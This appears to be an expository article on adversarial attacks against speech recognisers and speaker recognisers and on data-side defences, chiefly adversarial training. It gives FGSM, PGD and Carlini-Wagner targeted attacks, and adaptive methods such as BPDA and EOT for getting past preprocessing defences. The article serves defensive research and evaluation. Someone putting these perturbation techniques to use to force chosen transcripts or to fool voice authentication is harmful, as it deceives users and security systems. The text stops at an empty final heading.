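# Defending speech models by changing the data: adversarial training, gradient hiding, transferability blocking and randomisation

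## Adversarial audio and defences that change the data

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake while a human still perceives the original content. In audio, the alteration is usually a faint, computed noise added to a recording. A listener hears the same sentence, but the model may transcribe other words, mistake the voice for someone else's, or follow an instruction it would normally refuse. The idea came from research on image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first successful attack on a speech recogniser (a model that turns speech into text) to 2015, and the first on a speaker recogniser (a model that identifies or verifies who is speaking) to 2018.

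A defender can redesign a speech model, add a second model that screens its inputs, or keep the design and change the data. The data can be the recordings the model trains on or the audio it receives in use. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, paired with their correct labels, to the training data. Gradient hiding removes the gradient, the mathematical signal that guides most attacks, or makes it useless or misleading. Transferability blocking targets attacks prepared on a different model. Randomisation randomly changes the incoming audio so that the attacker cannot predict exactly what the model will receive.

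### From waveform to text or identity

Digital speech is a list of numbers called samples. A recording made at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples a second, and 16-bit audio stores each one as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, which most software rescales to between −1 and 1. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, an early neural speech recogniser, turns these numbers into text. The software cuts the waveform into 50 frames a second and summarises how each frame's energy is spread across the audible frequencies. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then gives each frame a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank".

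DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) because its training data do not show which frame carries which letter. CTC reduces a string of frame symbols to text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks, so "c c a blank t t" becomes "cat". The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all the frame strings that reduce to it. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, so a more probable transcript has a lower loss. To produce text, a decoder either takes the most likely symbol at each frame (greedy decoding) or follows several candidate strings at once (beam search).

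*A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Feng, Hebbar and colleagues, 2023) traces how later recognisers moved from recurrent networks to the transformer, a network built on a mechanism called attention, and includes OpenAI's Whisper (2022) among its examples. In an attention model of this kind, an encoder turns the recording into an internal representation, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text it has already written. A spoken language model, a large language model that takes audio as input, also writes its reply piece by piece. An attacker needs only the loss, which in all these cases is still the negative log-probability of some text given some audio.

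The usual measure of a speech recogniser is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the output, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "turn the lights off" and the model outputs "turn the light on", two of four words are wrong and the WER is 50%. The WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "stop" and the model outputs "please stop the car", it has inserted three words into a one-word transcript, so the WER is 300%. A high WER does not mean that an attacker got the sentence he wanted. For attacks that aim for a chosen sentence, researchers report an attack success rate instead. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the output matched the chosen phrase exactly.

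A speaker recogniser starts from similar acoustic features but makes its decision by comparing recordings. Lan and colleagues divide the process into training, enrolment and recognition. In training, the model learns to map recordings to vectors (embeddings) so that two recordings of the same person land close together. At enrolment, the system stores a vector for each user. At recognition, it compares the vector of a new recording with the stored ones. Speaker identification returns the enrolled person who fits best. In speaker verification, the user also claims an identity, and the system accepts the claim if the similarity score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. The standard measure for verification is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where these two kinds of mistake are equally frequent.

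### What the gradient gives an attacker

Training a speech model and attacking it use the same calculation. In training, the audio stays fixed and an algorithm computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter of the model moved slightly. Training then moves the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the waveform. This gradient has one number per audio sample, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that sample changes. The calculation requires every stage from the samples to the loss to be differentiable, as every stage is in DeepSpeech, including the conversion into frequencies.

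Write x for the waveform, δ for the perturbation added to it and g for the gradient of the loss L at x. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N

If no sample may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, because every term is then positive. Random noise of the same size makes some terms positive and others negative, so most of the effect cancels. In the simple case where all N entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the aligned perturbation changes the loss about √N times as much as random signs typically do. A ten-second clip at 16 kHz has 160,000 samples, so the factor is 400. A model can therefore handle ordinary background hiss well and still fail on computed noise that is no louder.

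How an attacker uses the gradient depends on the goal. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct answer y and accepts any error that results. A targeted attack lowers the loss of an answer t that the attacker has chosen. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks on speech recognisers as usually uninteresting, since a misspelt word in a transcript does little for an adversary. That is too dismissive for some uses, because a hospital or an emergency service cannot use a transcript with most of its words wrong, even if nobody chose the wrong words. In speaker verification, the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks nearly disappears. Lan and colleagues class every attack there as targeted because the only possible outputs are yes and no.

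### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. In most speech work it limits the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single sample, with samples scaled from −1 to 1. A budget of 0.001 allows each sample to change by up to about 33 of the 32,768 steps on one side of the 16-bit scale. Relative to full scale, the loudest value the format can hold, this is 20 · log₁₀(0.001) = −60 dB.

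Other authors measure the Euclidean size (the L₂ norm), the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every one of the 160,000 samples in a ten-second clip changes by 0.001, a thousandth of full scale, the Euclidean size is 0.001 × √160,000 = 0.4. The same limit per sample therefore allows a larger Euclidean size in a longer clip. A guarantee against Euclidean changes of up to 0.1 would not cover this perturbation, even though each sample changes so little. A third measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares the power of the speech with that of the perturbation. For a recording with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, changing every sample by 0.001 gives a ratio of about 34 dB.

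None of these numbers shows whether a person will notice a perturbation. One within a small budget may still be audible as hiss in a pause, while a loud vowel can hide a larger one, because strong sounds mask weaker ones at nearby frequencies. Some attacks use masking directly. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, describe one that first finds a perturbation that fools the recogniser and then reshapes it to keep it below what people can hear.

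### Three gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the linear approximation above at its word and makes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the model, y the correct answer and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step. FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. The 2018 attack on a speaker recogniser also used FGSM. Huynh and colleagues report that it cut the system's accuracy from 81% to 62.25% and raised its false-positive rate from 16% to 46%.

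One large step can overshoot, because the gradient at x describes the loss only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π keeps the result within the budget by clipping every sample that differs from its original value by more than ε, and it also keeps the waveform between −1 and 1. PGD commonly starts from a random point within the budget; the older basic iterative method is the same procedure started from x itself. The number of steps strongly affects the strength of the attack, so readers can't judge that strength in a PGD test without knowing the number of steps, α and ε.

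Huynh and colleagues summarise an experiment that tested FGSM and PGD on DeepSpeech2 and a transformer model. FGSM raised the WER of DeepSpeech2 by 78% and that of the transformer by 7%. PGD broke DeepSpeech2 completely but could not practically fool the transformer. Results for one architecture may therefore not hold for another, and both systems predate the recognisers now in use.

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the quietest perturbation that produces a chosen transcript, whereas FGSM and PGD look for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget. The optimiser minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a weighted CTC loss for the target phrase, subject to a cap on loudness. Whenever it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the cap, until it can find no further solution. Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech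 collection, and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. They reached the target in every case, with a mean distortion of −31 dB.

These decibels are relative to the loudest sample of the clip, so they are not directly comparable with the −60 dB above. A distortion of −31 dB is about 2.8% of the clip's peak. In a clip that peaks at half of full scale, this is 0.014, or fourteen times a budget of 0.001. A refined loss function reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB, but the resulting examples reliably fooled only a greedy decoder. The attack could also make five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech (mean distortion −20 dB) and make speech transcribe as nothing. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card of the period.

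The experiment dates from 2018 and tested only one model. The attacker had two large advantages: full access to the model, and the ability to feed it a digital file directly instead of playing the audio through a loudspeaker, across a room and into a microphone. The experiment still showed that speech recognisers have no natural protection against targeted attacks, which some earlier researchers had thought were much harder in speech than in images.

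### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can still attack in two ways. The first is to send the model many inputs and use the outputs to improve the attack. Huynh and colleagues describe genetic algorithms that do this by repeatedly selecting and mutating the most promising noisy copies of a recording. One reached 87% targeted success on a small model that recognised single words, while a variant that added an estimated gradient reached 35% on DeepSpeech. The second is to run a white-box attack on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* that an attacker can build the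 surrogate by querying the target and training a substitute on its outputs.

An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against model and defence together. Lan and colleagues call resistance to attackers who don't know the defence "the minimum requirement" for a feasible defence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines white-box attacks broadly enough to include adaptive ones. However, many experimental papers label an attack "white-box" when the attacker had the gradients of the bare model but ignored the defence in front of it, so the result describes a non-adaptive attack.

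### Five methods of modifying data

A 2019 survey by Qiu, Liu and colleagues, *Review of Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Attack and Defense Technologies*, sorts defences into those that modify the data, those that modify the model and those that add an auxiliary tool, such as a separate network that cleans the input. It lists five methods of modifying data. Wu and colleagues use the same three groups and the same five methods for brain and heart signals, which are waveforms like speech. They define data modification as changing either the training set or the input at test time.

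| Method | What changes | When it usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The training set gains adversarial examples with correct labels | Training |
| Gradient hiding | The attacker's gradient vanishes or misleads, often because of a processing step before the model | Mostly test time, sometimes a by-product of training |
| Blocking transferability | The training set gains perturbed inputs that the model learns to reject | Training |
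| Data compression | The input loses detail, for example through a lossy audio codec | Test time |
| Data randomisation | The input gains random noise or another random change | Test time, often with matching noise in training |

The five defences can overlap, because four of them are procedures and gradient hiding is an effect. A compressor that rounds samples to coarse steps removes some small perturbations. Its gradient is also zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so compression can hide gradients whether or not its designer meant it to. Drawing fresh noise for every input can also hide gradients, because the attacker's gradient then changes from one calculation to the next. Vakanski (2024), in *Lecture 7 Defenses against Evasion Attacks*, lists randomised gradients as a form of gradient masking, another name for gradient hiding.

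Other surveys classify these defences differently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses three main categories: gradient masking, robust optimisation (which includes adversarial training) and detection. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021) treats adversarial training as a change to the training process, and only randomisation, compression and denoising as changes to the input data. It lists feature squeezing, which reduces the precision of an input, under compression, whereas Qiu and colleagues list it under changes to the model. For anyone testing a defence, these labels matter less than whether the defence is built into the model's parameters or acts on inputs at run time before they reach the model, because the attacker has to treat the two differently.

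### Why the test has to be adaptive

Some defences apply a transformation T, such as compression or added noise, to every recording before the model f receives it. The simplest experiment computes adversarial examples on f alone, passes them through T and counts how many still work. Often few do, because the perturbations depend on fine detail in the waveform and were not chosen to survive T. The experiment shows only that T disrupts these examples, not whether other perturbations of the same size would fool the complete system f(T(x)), which is a different function from f and has its own adversarial examples.

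An adaptive attacker searches directly for perturbations that survive the transformation T, by maximising L(f(T(x + δ)), y). If T is differentiable, the attacker can use ordinary PGD and include T in the gradient calculation. If T has no useful gradient, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real defence in the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. If T is random, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average effect over many random draws. In speech, Huynh and colleagues reported that rebuilding the audio with a neural vocoder before recognition lowered the success rate of attacks, but an attacker with access to the vocoder could fool it and the recogniser together.

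Defences should also be tested against the strongest attack available because their security depends on the worst perturbation within the budget, and an attack finds only some perturbations. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one may mean either that the defence is strong or that the search was poor. If a model keeps 70% accuracy under one attack, its accuracy under the worst permitted attack is 70% or lower, possibly zero. Only a mathematical proof can establish a minimum for that worst-case accuracy, and NIST describes most mitigations as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without a guarantee against later techniques.

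Most real attackers lack the parameters of a commercial recogniser, and a defence that stops only uninformed attackers can still have some value. That value lasts only while the defence stays secret, which is hard to ensure once someone has published it or shipped it in a product. A sound evaluation reports results against attackers who know about the defence and against those who do not. The difference shows how much the protection depends on the attacker's ignorance.

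Adversarial training is the easiest of these defences to test fairly. Its effect is entirely in the model's parameters, so a white-box attack on the trained model already takes the defence into account. The attack still has to be strong, with enough steps and a loss suited to the goal.

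## Adversarial training of speech models

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make a model's average loss on the training recordings as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has altered each recording in the most damaging way the budget allows. Madry and colleagues gave this aim its standard form in 2018, and Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, applied it to audio:

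min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the model with those weights, x for a recording, y for its correct transcript or speaker, and E for the average over the training set. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

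Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack, usually PGD. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the training loss can underestimate the true worst-case loss.

### One training update and its cost

With PGD as the inner attack, one update runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a clip x and its correct transcript y.
2. It runs K steps of PGD against the current model, changing the audio but not the weights.
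3. It runs the model once more on the altered clip, still with the correct transcript y as the label. This time it passes the gradient back to the weights and changes them so that the loss falls.

The program then discards the perturbation. The weight update changes the model's weak points slightly, so the program needs to compute a new attack the next time it trains on the same clip.

Each of the K attack steps takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and the weight update takes another. With K = 7, this makes eight forward-backward passes where ordinary training needs one, so a training run of three days becomes one of about 24. FGSM, with K = 1, only doubles the cost. Many developers also keep clean recordings in the mix. Jati and colleagues filled half of each batch with clean clips and half with altered ones, and minimised

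(1 − w) · L(x, y) + w · L(x + δ, y)

with w = 0.5, which adds one more pass for every clean clip. They trained with ten PGD steps and wrote that they could not afford more.

Generating adversarial examples once and storing them takes less computation than generating them throughout training. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) did this for one component of its defence, because generating such strong attacks, of up to 200 steps, during training could have taken months. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which calls adversarial fine-tuning the most effective baseline defence, proposes a variant that attacks a fixed base model instead of the model being trained. In both cases, the examples target a fixed model, so they are not adapted to new weaknesses that appear during training.

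### How it differs from noise augmentation

Developers of speech models routinely add background noise or echo to their training recordings, or change their speed. Like adversarial training, this noise augmentation pairs an altered recording with its correct label, but the alteration is random and does not depend on the model. In the formula above, it replaces the maximum over δ with an average over random noise.

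Jati and colleagues trained a speaker recogniser on recordings with added white noise scaled to the attack's budget. This raised accuracy on clean speech from 94% to 95% but lowered accuracy under FGSM from 25% to 17%. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy was zero with or without the noise.

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, reached a more favourable conclusion with four speech recognisers. They trained each one with no augmentation, with changes of speed only, and with changes of speed, background noise and echo. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack with full access to each model. Full augmentation had its largest effect on one of the two attention-based models, where the share of attacks that produced the exact target phrase fell from 88% to 74%. The attack also needed a louder perturbation on that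 model, with the signal-to-noise ratio (averaged over short segments) falling from 9.3 to 6.7 dB. Despite the augmentation, the attack succeeded every time against a transformer and a model built on wav2vec 2.0, and its first success on the transformer took only about 20 steps.

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness and should be standard practice. The recommendation is reasonable because noise augmentation requires few extra resources and did no serious harm in their tests, but the protection is weak, since attacks still succeeded at least 74% of the time. It is also unclear whether noise caused the gains. On the wav2vec model, training with speed changes alone forced the attacker to use a clearly louder perturbation, while the full mixture with noise and echo made almost no difference.

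### What speech makes harder

Most of the theory and early practice of adversarial training comes from image classification, where a model gives one label to an input of fixed size. A speech recogniser's loss covers a whole transcript. In an attention model, this loss is a sum with one term for each piece of text. During training, the decoder usually predicts each piece from the correct preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own output, so one early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the transcript. The perturbation that raises the training loss most is therefore not always the one that produces the most wrong words.

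The attacker must also choose which part of the transcript to target. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) describes three attacks on a recogniser that combines CTC with attention. One computes the gradient for a fixed window of the output text, another slides the window along the text to spread the perturbation over the whole utterance, and the third applies FGSM to the CTC part. The attacks raised an ordinary model's WER to as much as 90%, and adversarial training reduced this only to 55%.

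Recordings also vary in length. Software pads the shorter ones with silence to process several at once, and a careless implementation would let the attack alter the padding or count it when calculating the perturbation limit. A fixed Euclidean limit is tighter per sample in a longer clip. One remedy is to set the limit in proportion to the size of the speech signal and measure both the perturbation and the signal over the unpadded samples only. Long clips take more memory and time in every pass, and adversarial training multiplies the number of passes.

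Joshi and colleagues report that the loss doesn't converge to a useful level during full adversarial training of a speech recogniser. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a recogniser must learn early in training which stretch of audio belongs to which part of the text, and the attack disturbs the audio before the model has found a stable match. The usual remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer first trains the model on clean speech and then continues on adversarial examples at a lower learning rate (a tenth of the original in their experiment).

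### Aurora-4: robustness to noise or to attack?

*Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first uses of adversarial examples in training a speech recogniser. It avoided the sequence problem by using a hybrid system, in which a neural network assigns each short frame of audio to a fragment of a speech sound and a separate decoder assembles the words. Each frame has one correct label, so the network can use the same loss as an image classifier. For each batch, the training program updated the weights on the original data, then perturbed the data with one FGSM step against the updated network and trained on the result. The perturbation changed the acoustic features computed from the recording, so its size, ε = 0.3, cannot be compared with a limit on changes to audio samples.

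Aurora-4 consists of read newspaper text in four test sets: clean speech (A), speech with added noise (B), speech through a different microphone (C), and speech with both (D). The network had already trained on a mixture of clean and noisy recordings. Adding FGSM examples to the training data lowered the average WER from 11.05% to 9.49%, with the largest gain on set D, from 18.11% to 14.75%. WER on the clean set A rose from 3.21% to 3.51%.

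Sun and colleagues then added teacher-student training. A teacher network learns from clean speech, and a student network receives noisy versions of the same sentences and learns to match both the correct labels and the teacher's output probabilities. This lowered the average WER to 9.70% without adversarial examples and to 8.50% with them, 23% below the original 11.05%. On the clean speech of set A, the WER was 2.86% without the examples and 3.08% with them, so the examples again reduced accuracy slightly. As a control, Sun and colleagues replaced the sign of the gradient with random signs, keeping the perturbation the same size. The average WER was then 9.48%, barely better than with teacher-student training alone, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation, not the extra data.

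Huynh and colleagues later listed the 23% gain under adversarial training as a protection against attacks, but none of the test sets contains an adversarial example. The sets measure resistance to noise and to a change of microphone, and Sun and colleagues say that they were aiming at natural data. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, CHiME-4, which has recordings from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas (the error rate on real recordings fell from 30.55% to 28.82%). The experiment therefore does not show how well the network would have resisted even a one-step attack. About half of the 23% gain came from teacher-student training.

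### Speaker recognition under a stronger attack

Jati and colleagues attacked their models directly on the waveform, with full access to the models. Their speaker recogniser was a small convolutional network with 219,000 parameters that identified which of 251 people was speaking. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.002, about 30 dB below the speech. Without a defence, accuracy fell from 94% on clean speech to 25% under FGSM and to zero under PGD with 100 steps.

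Training on FGSM examples lowered accuracy to 82% on clean speech and 20% under FGSM itself, and left it at zero under 100-step PGD. A regularisation method that penalises a network whose output changes quickly with its input reached 96% on clean speech and 44% under FGSM. It also scored zero under 100-step PGD, so testing it only with FGSM would have made it look like a partial defence.

Training on ten-step PGD examples produced a model with 92% accuracy on clean speech and 73% under FGSM. Its accuracy under PGD fell only slightly as the number of attack steps increased, from about 48% at ten steps to 45% at twenty and 43% at a hundred. This suggests that further PGD steps would cause few additional errors within the same perturbation budget, although a different attack might cause more. Accuracy fell to 9% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises the Euclidean size of the perturbation,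 which the model had not been trained to resist.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean speech by two percentage points and raised accuracy on attacked clips from 0% to 43%. That is too low for a login system, since an attacker would still succeed more often than not. The 2020 experiment covered only untargeted attacks on one small model with a fixed list of speakers. *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) proposes a variant that starts from the same min-max problem.

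### Fine-tuning a recogniser, with and without a denoiser

Joshi and colleagues applied adversarial training to a full-size recogniser, a Conformer (a transformer with added convolutions) trained on LibriSpeech, which contains 960 hours of read audiobooks. They fine-tuned it on seven-step PGD examples whose budgets varied at random between 0.0001 and 0.02. They also tested a denoiser, a separate network meant to restore the original waveform from the attacked one before it reaches the recogniser. They trained the denoiser on stored adversarial examples and, in two further systems, fine-tuned it against fresh attacks on the denoiser and recogniser together. One of these systems updated both networks, while the other updated only the denoiser.

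All attacks were targeted and adaptive, so the attacker could also compute gradients through the denoiser. The tests used the first 100 utterances of the LibriSpeech test set. The table gives results at a budget of 0.01. Every defended system also added faint random noise to its input, so a separate row shows the effect of noise alone. The first four columns of figures give the WER against the correct transcript, where lower is better for the defender, and the last gives the WER against the attacker's phrase, where higher is better.

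| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Against target phrase, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53% | 11.56% | 63.63% | 97.81% | 40.71% |
| Noise only | 4.66% | 13.12% | 65.68% | 101.41% | 16.37% |
| Noise and denoiser | 4.95% | 21.65% | 40.61% | 94.05% | 55.40% |
| Noise and fine-tuned recogniser | 4.73% | 20.48% | 40.42% | 68.84% | 91.07% |
| Noise, denoiser and recogniser both fine-tuned | 5.22% | 6.00% | 12.19% | 62.36% | 97.94% |
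| Noise, denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser fixed | 5.64% | 9.65% | 10.29% | 25.40% | 100.05% |

The denoiser without fine-tuning, which had learned only from stored attacks, helped somewhat against seven-step attacks and hardly at all against 500-step attacks. Fine-tuning only the recogniser stopped the attacker from producing the chosen phrase, but two-thirds of the words were still wrong after 500 steps. Fine-tuning only the denoiser gave by far the best result. Joshi and colleagues had expected this arrangement to train more efficiently, because the denoiser is much smaller, and to avoid overfitting the recogniser to adversarial examples.

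How robust the system appears depends on the number of attack steps. With both networks fine-tuned, its WER was 12% against a seven-step attack, the number of steps used in training, and 62% against a 500-step attack. By contrast, Jati's speaker recogniser lost only about five points of accuracy when the attack went from ten steps to a hundred. Seven steps are evidently too few to test a recogniser that has to transcribe a whole sentence. Even the 500-step figures may overstate the defences' robustness, because the attacks tried to make the system output a chosen phrase and did not directly maximise errors in the correct transcript.

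A mistake in the paper's abstract reverses one of the findings. The abstract gives a mean "increase" of 22.3 points in WER under seven-step PGD for the system with the fixed recogniser, which would mean that the defence did harm. The detailed results show a decrease, from an average of 57.9% to 35.6% over five budgets. The abstract's other figures have the right sign. WER fell by 19.3 points under FGSM for the system with both networks fine-tuned. Under 500-step PGD with the recogniser fixed, it fell by 45.08 points when measured against the correct transcript and rose by 68.05 points when measured against the target phrase.

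These averages include some budgets at which the defence works and others at which almost no defence does. At a budget of 0.1, ten times the one in the table, the best system had a WER of 83% after 500 steps. Joshi and colleagues point out that a perturbation of this size is very audible and that ordinary noise at the same level would also do significant damage.

### Self-supervised models and Whisper

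Many current speech systems start from a self-supervised model, which learns general representations of speech from recordings without transcripts. Developers often leave this large model, called the backbone, unchanged and train only a small classifier on top of it for each task. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) tested three such backbones, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, on keyword spotting, intent classification, speaker identification and emotion recognition.

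Their attacks are stronger than those in the older studies. The perturbation had to stay 30 dB below the speech. Four attacks, two of them designed against the defence, each ran for 50 steps from two starting points. A clip counted as correct only if the model got it right under all four. More steps and restarts did not lower the accuracy further. Undefended models were between 0.5% and 7.5% accurate under attack.

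For wav2vec 2.0, Mousavi and colleagues also ran full adversarial training, which updates the backbone for every task:

| Task | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95.2% | 91.0% | 5.5% | 82.9% |
| Intent | 94.1% | 90.8% | 2.7% | 77.5% |
| Speaker | 87.6% | 82.1% | 0.5% | 53.0% |
| Emotion | 67.5% | 62.6% | 0.8% | 38.7% |

These large gains against an informed attacker show that adversarial training can work on modern speech models, but its effect depends heavily on the task. A model that chooses among a few keywords kept most of its accuracy, while speaker identification lost more than a third of its clean-speech accuracy.

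Full training cost 10.7 hours per task on one graphics card, so Mousavi and colleagues looked for a way to do the expensive part once. Their reasoning starts from a simple geometric condition. Let z(x) be the vector that the backbone passes to the classifier, and m(x) the distance from that vector to the nearest point where the classifier would change its answer. An attack cannot change the answer as long as

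‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ < m(x)

A developer can therefore reduce how far the attack moves the vector, or increase the distance to the boundary. The first stage of the method trains the backbone adversarially on 100 hours of unlabelled speech, to reduce how far an attack can move the model's internal representations. Each later task will combine the backbone's layers differently, so the loss covers all layers and gives most weight to the one that moves furthest. A second term keeps the representations of clean speech close to the original ones. After a developer has trained a classifier on clean data, the second stage pushes the classifier's boundaries away from the clean examples.

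Averaged over the three backbones and four tasks, the complete method raised accuracy under attack by 50.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2. On wav2vec 2.0, it averaged 50.4% under attack, compared with 63.0% for full adversarial training. It needs 18.9 hours once per backbone and 0.37 hours per task, so it takes less total time than full adversarial training from the second task on. When Mousavi and colleagues removed the term that protects clean speech, the attack changed the representations even less, but clean accuracy fell by another 18.7 points and accuracy under attack by 30.3, because representations that barely change with any input no longer distinguish words or speakers.

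All four tasks are classification, and a result on keywords doesn't carry over to free transcription. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports transcription results for OpenAI's Whisper-small. Standard adversarial training raised the model's WER on clean English speech from 4.75% to 5.72% and lowered its WER under PGD from 61.06% to 8.69%. Three other forms of adversarial training gave similar results, with clean WERs between 5.70% and 5.86%. A short audio prefix that normally makes Whisper output nothing resulted in a WER of 99.52% for the undefended model and 6.11% for the adversarially trained model.

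These numbers look much better than Joshi's, but the attacker was weaker. Liao and colleagues computed every perturbation on the undefended Whisper-small and then tested them on the trained model, so they measured transfer rather than robustness to a white-box attack. A variant of FGSM designed to transfer well between models produced a WER of 30.29% on the trained Whisper, three times as high as PGD did. An attacker with the trained model's own gradients would probably do better. These tests also used only perturbations added to the waveform. Under an attack that alters speech features and rebuilds the audio from them, the trained model had a WER of 71.26%.

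A smaller study shows why the loss on clean speech needs checking. In *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations*, Zaatiti, Hajri and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise single spoken Arabic letters from the output of wav2vec 2.0. Perturbations cut its accuracy roughly in half, and according to the abstract, adversarial training limited the drop to 9% while preserving accuracy on clean speech. But the text of the paper reports that clean test accuracy fell from 66% to 58.96% after adversarial training. The study also seems to have perturbed wav2vec 2.0's output vectors directly, and an attacker with only a microphone or an audio file can't set those freely.

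### The price on clean speech

A simple model shows why robustness can cost accuracy. Suppose a classifier's score for the right answer is a weighted sum of the audio samples, w₁x₁ + … + w_Nx_N. The worst perturbation within a budget of ε per sample lowers this score by exactly

ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_N|)

Adversarial training therefore penalises spreading weight over many samples. The classifier has to stop using cues that are individually weak but together would have helped on clean speech. Deep networks are not linear, but the same conflict arises when small details of a recording are both informative and easy to alter.

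For a model that rarely makes mistakes, a drop in accuracy can look smaller than it is when given in percentage points, so the following table converts the results to error rates on clean inputs.

| Study | Model and task | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Hybrid recogniser, Aurora-4 set A, FGSM examples | 3.21% | 3.51% | +9% |
| *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* | CTC/attention recogniser | 18.3% | 16.5% | −10% |
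| Jati and colleagues | Speaker identification, ten-step PGD | 6% | 8% | +33% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Conformer, recogniser fine-tuned | 4.53% | 4.73% | +4% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Conformer, denoiser fine-tuned | 4.53% | 5.64% | +25% |
| Zaatiti and colleagues | Arabic letters | 34% | 41% | +21% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small, English | 4.75% | 5.72% | +20% |
| Mousavi and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0, mean of four tasks, full training | 13.9% | 18.4% | +32% |

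The one recogniser that improved had started with the highest WER of the speech recognisers. Adversarial examples may have acted as extra training data for it, much as they helped Sun's network on noisy speech. Whisper also appeared to improve in Liao's tests on Mandarin, where its character error rate on clean speech fell from 6.29% to 5.51%. The comparison is uneven, though, because the undefended model was trained on the smaller development set and the defended models on the full training set.

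Protection depends more on the quality of the inner attack than on how much accuracy on clean speech a developer gives up. Across the three fine-tuned systems in Joshi's experiments, larger losses of clean accuracy did come with more protection. In Jati's experiments, however, FGSM training reduced clean accuracy by twelve points and gained nothing against PGD, while PGD training reduced clean accuracy by only two points and gained 43 points against PGD.

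A developer pays this price on every recording and gets the benefit only on attacked ones. With Liao's figures for Whisper-small, adversarial training adds about 10,000 wrong words per million on clean speech. If p is the share of attacked speech, measured in words, the trained model makes fewer errors overall when

5.72(1 − p) + 8.69p < 4.75(1 − p) + 61.06p

which holds once p exceeds about 1.8%. For a service that transcribes meetings, where few recordings are likely to be attacks, ordinary training would then give better transcripts. The calculation treats all wrong words as equally harmful. In a system that carries out spoken payments, one successful attack can cost more than thousands of misspelt words, and the developer may reasonably accept the extra errors for much rarer attacks.

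## Attacks that adversarial training does not cover

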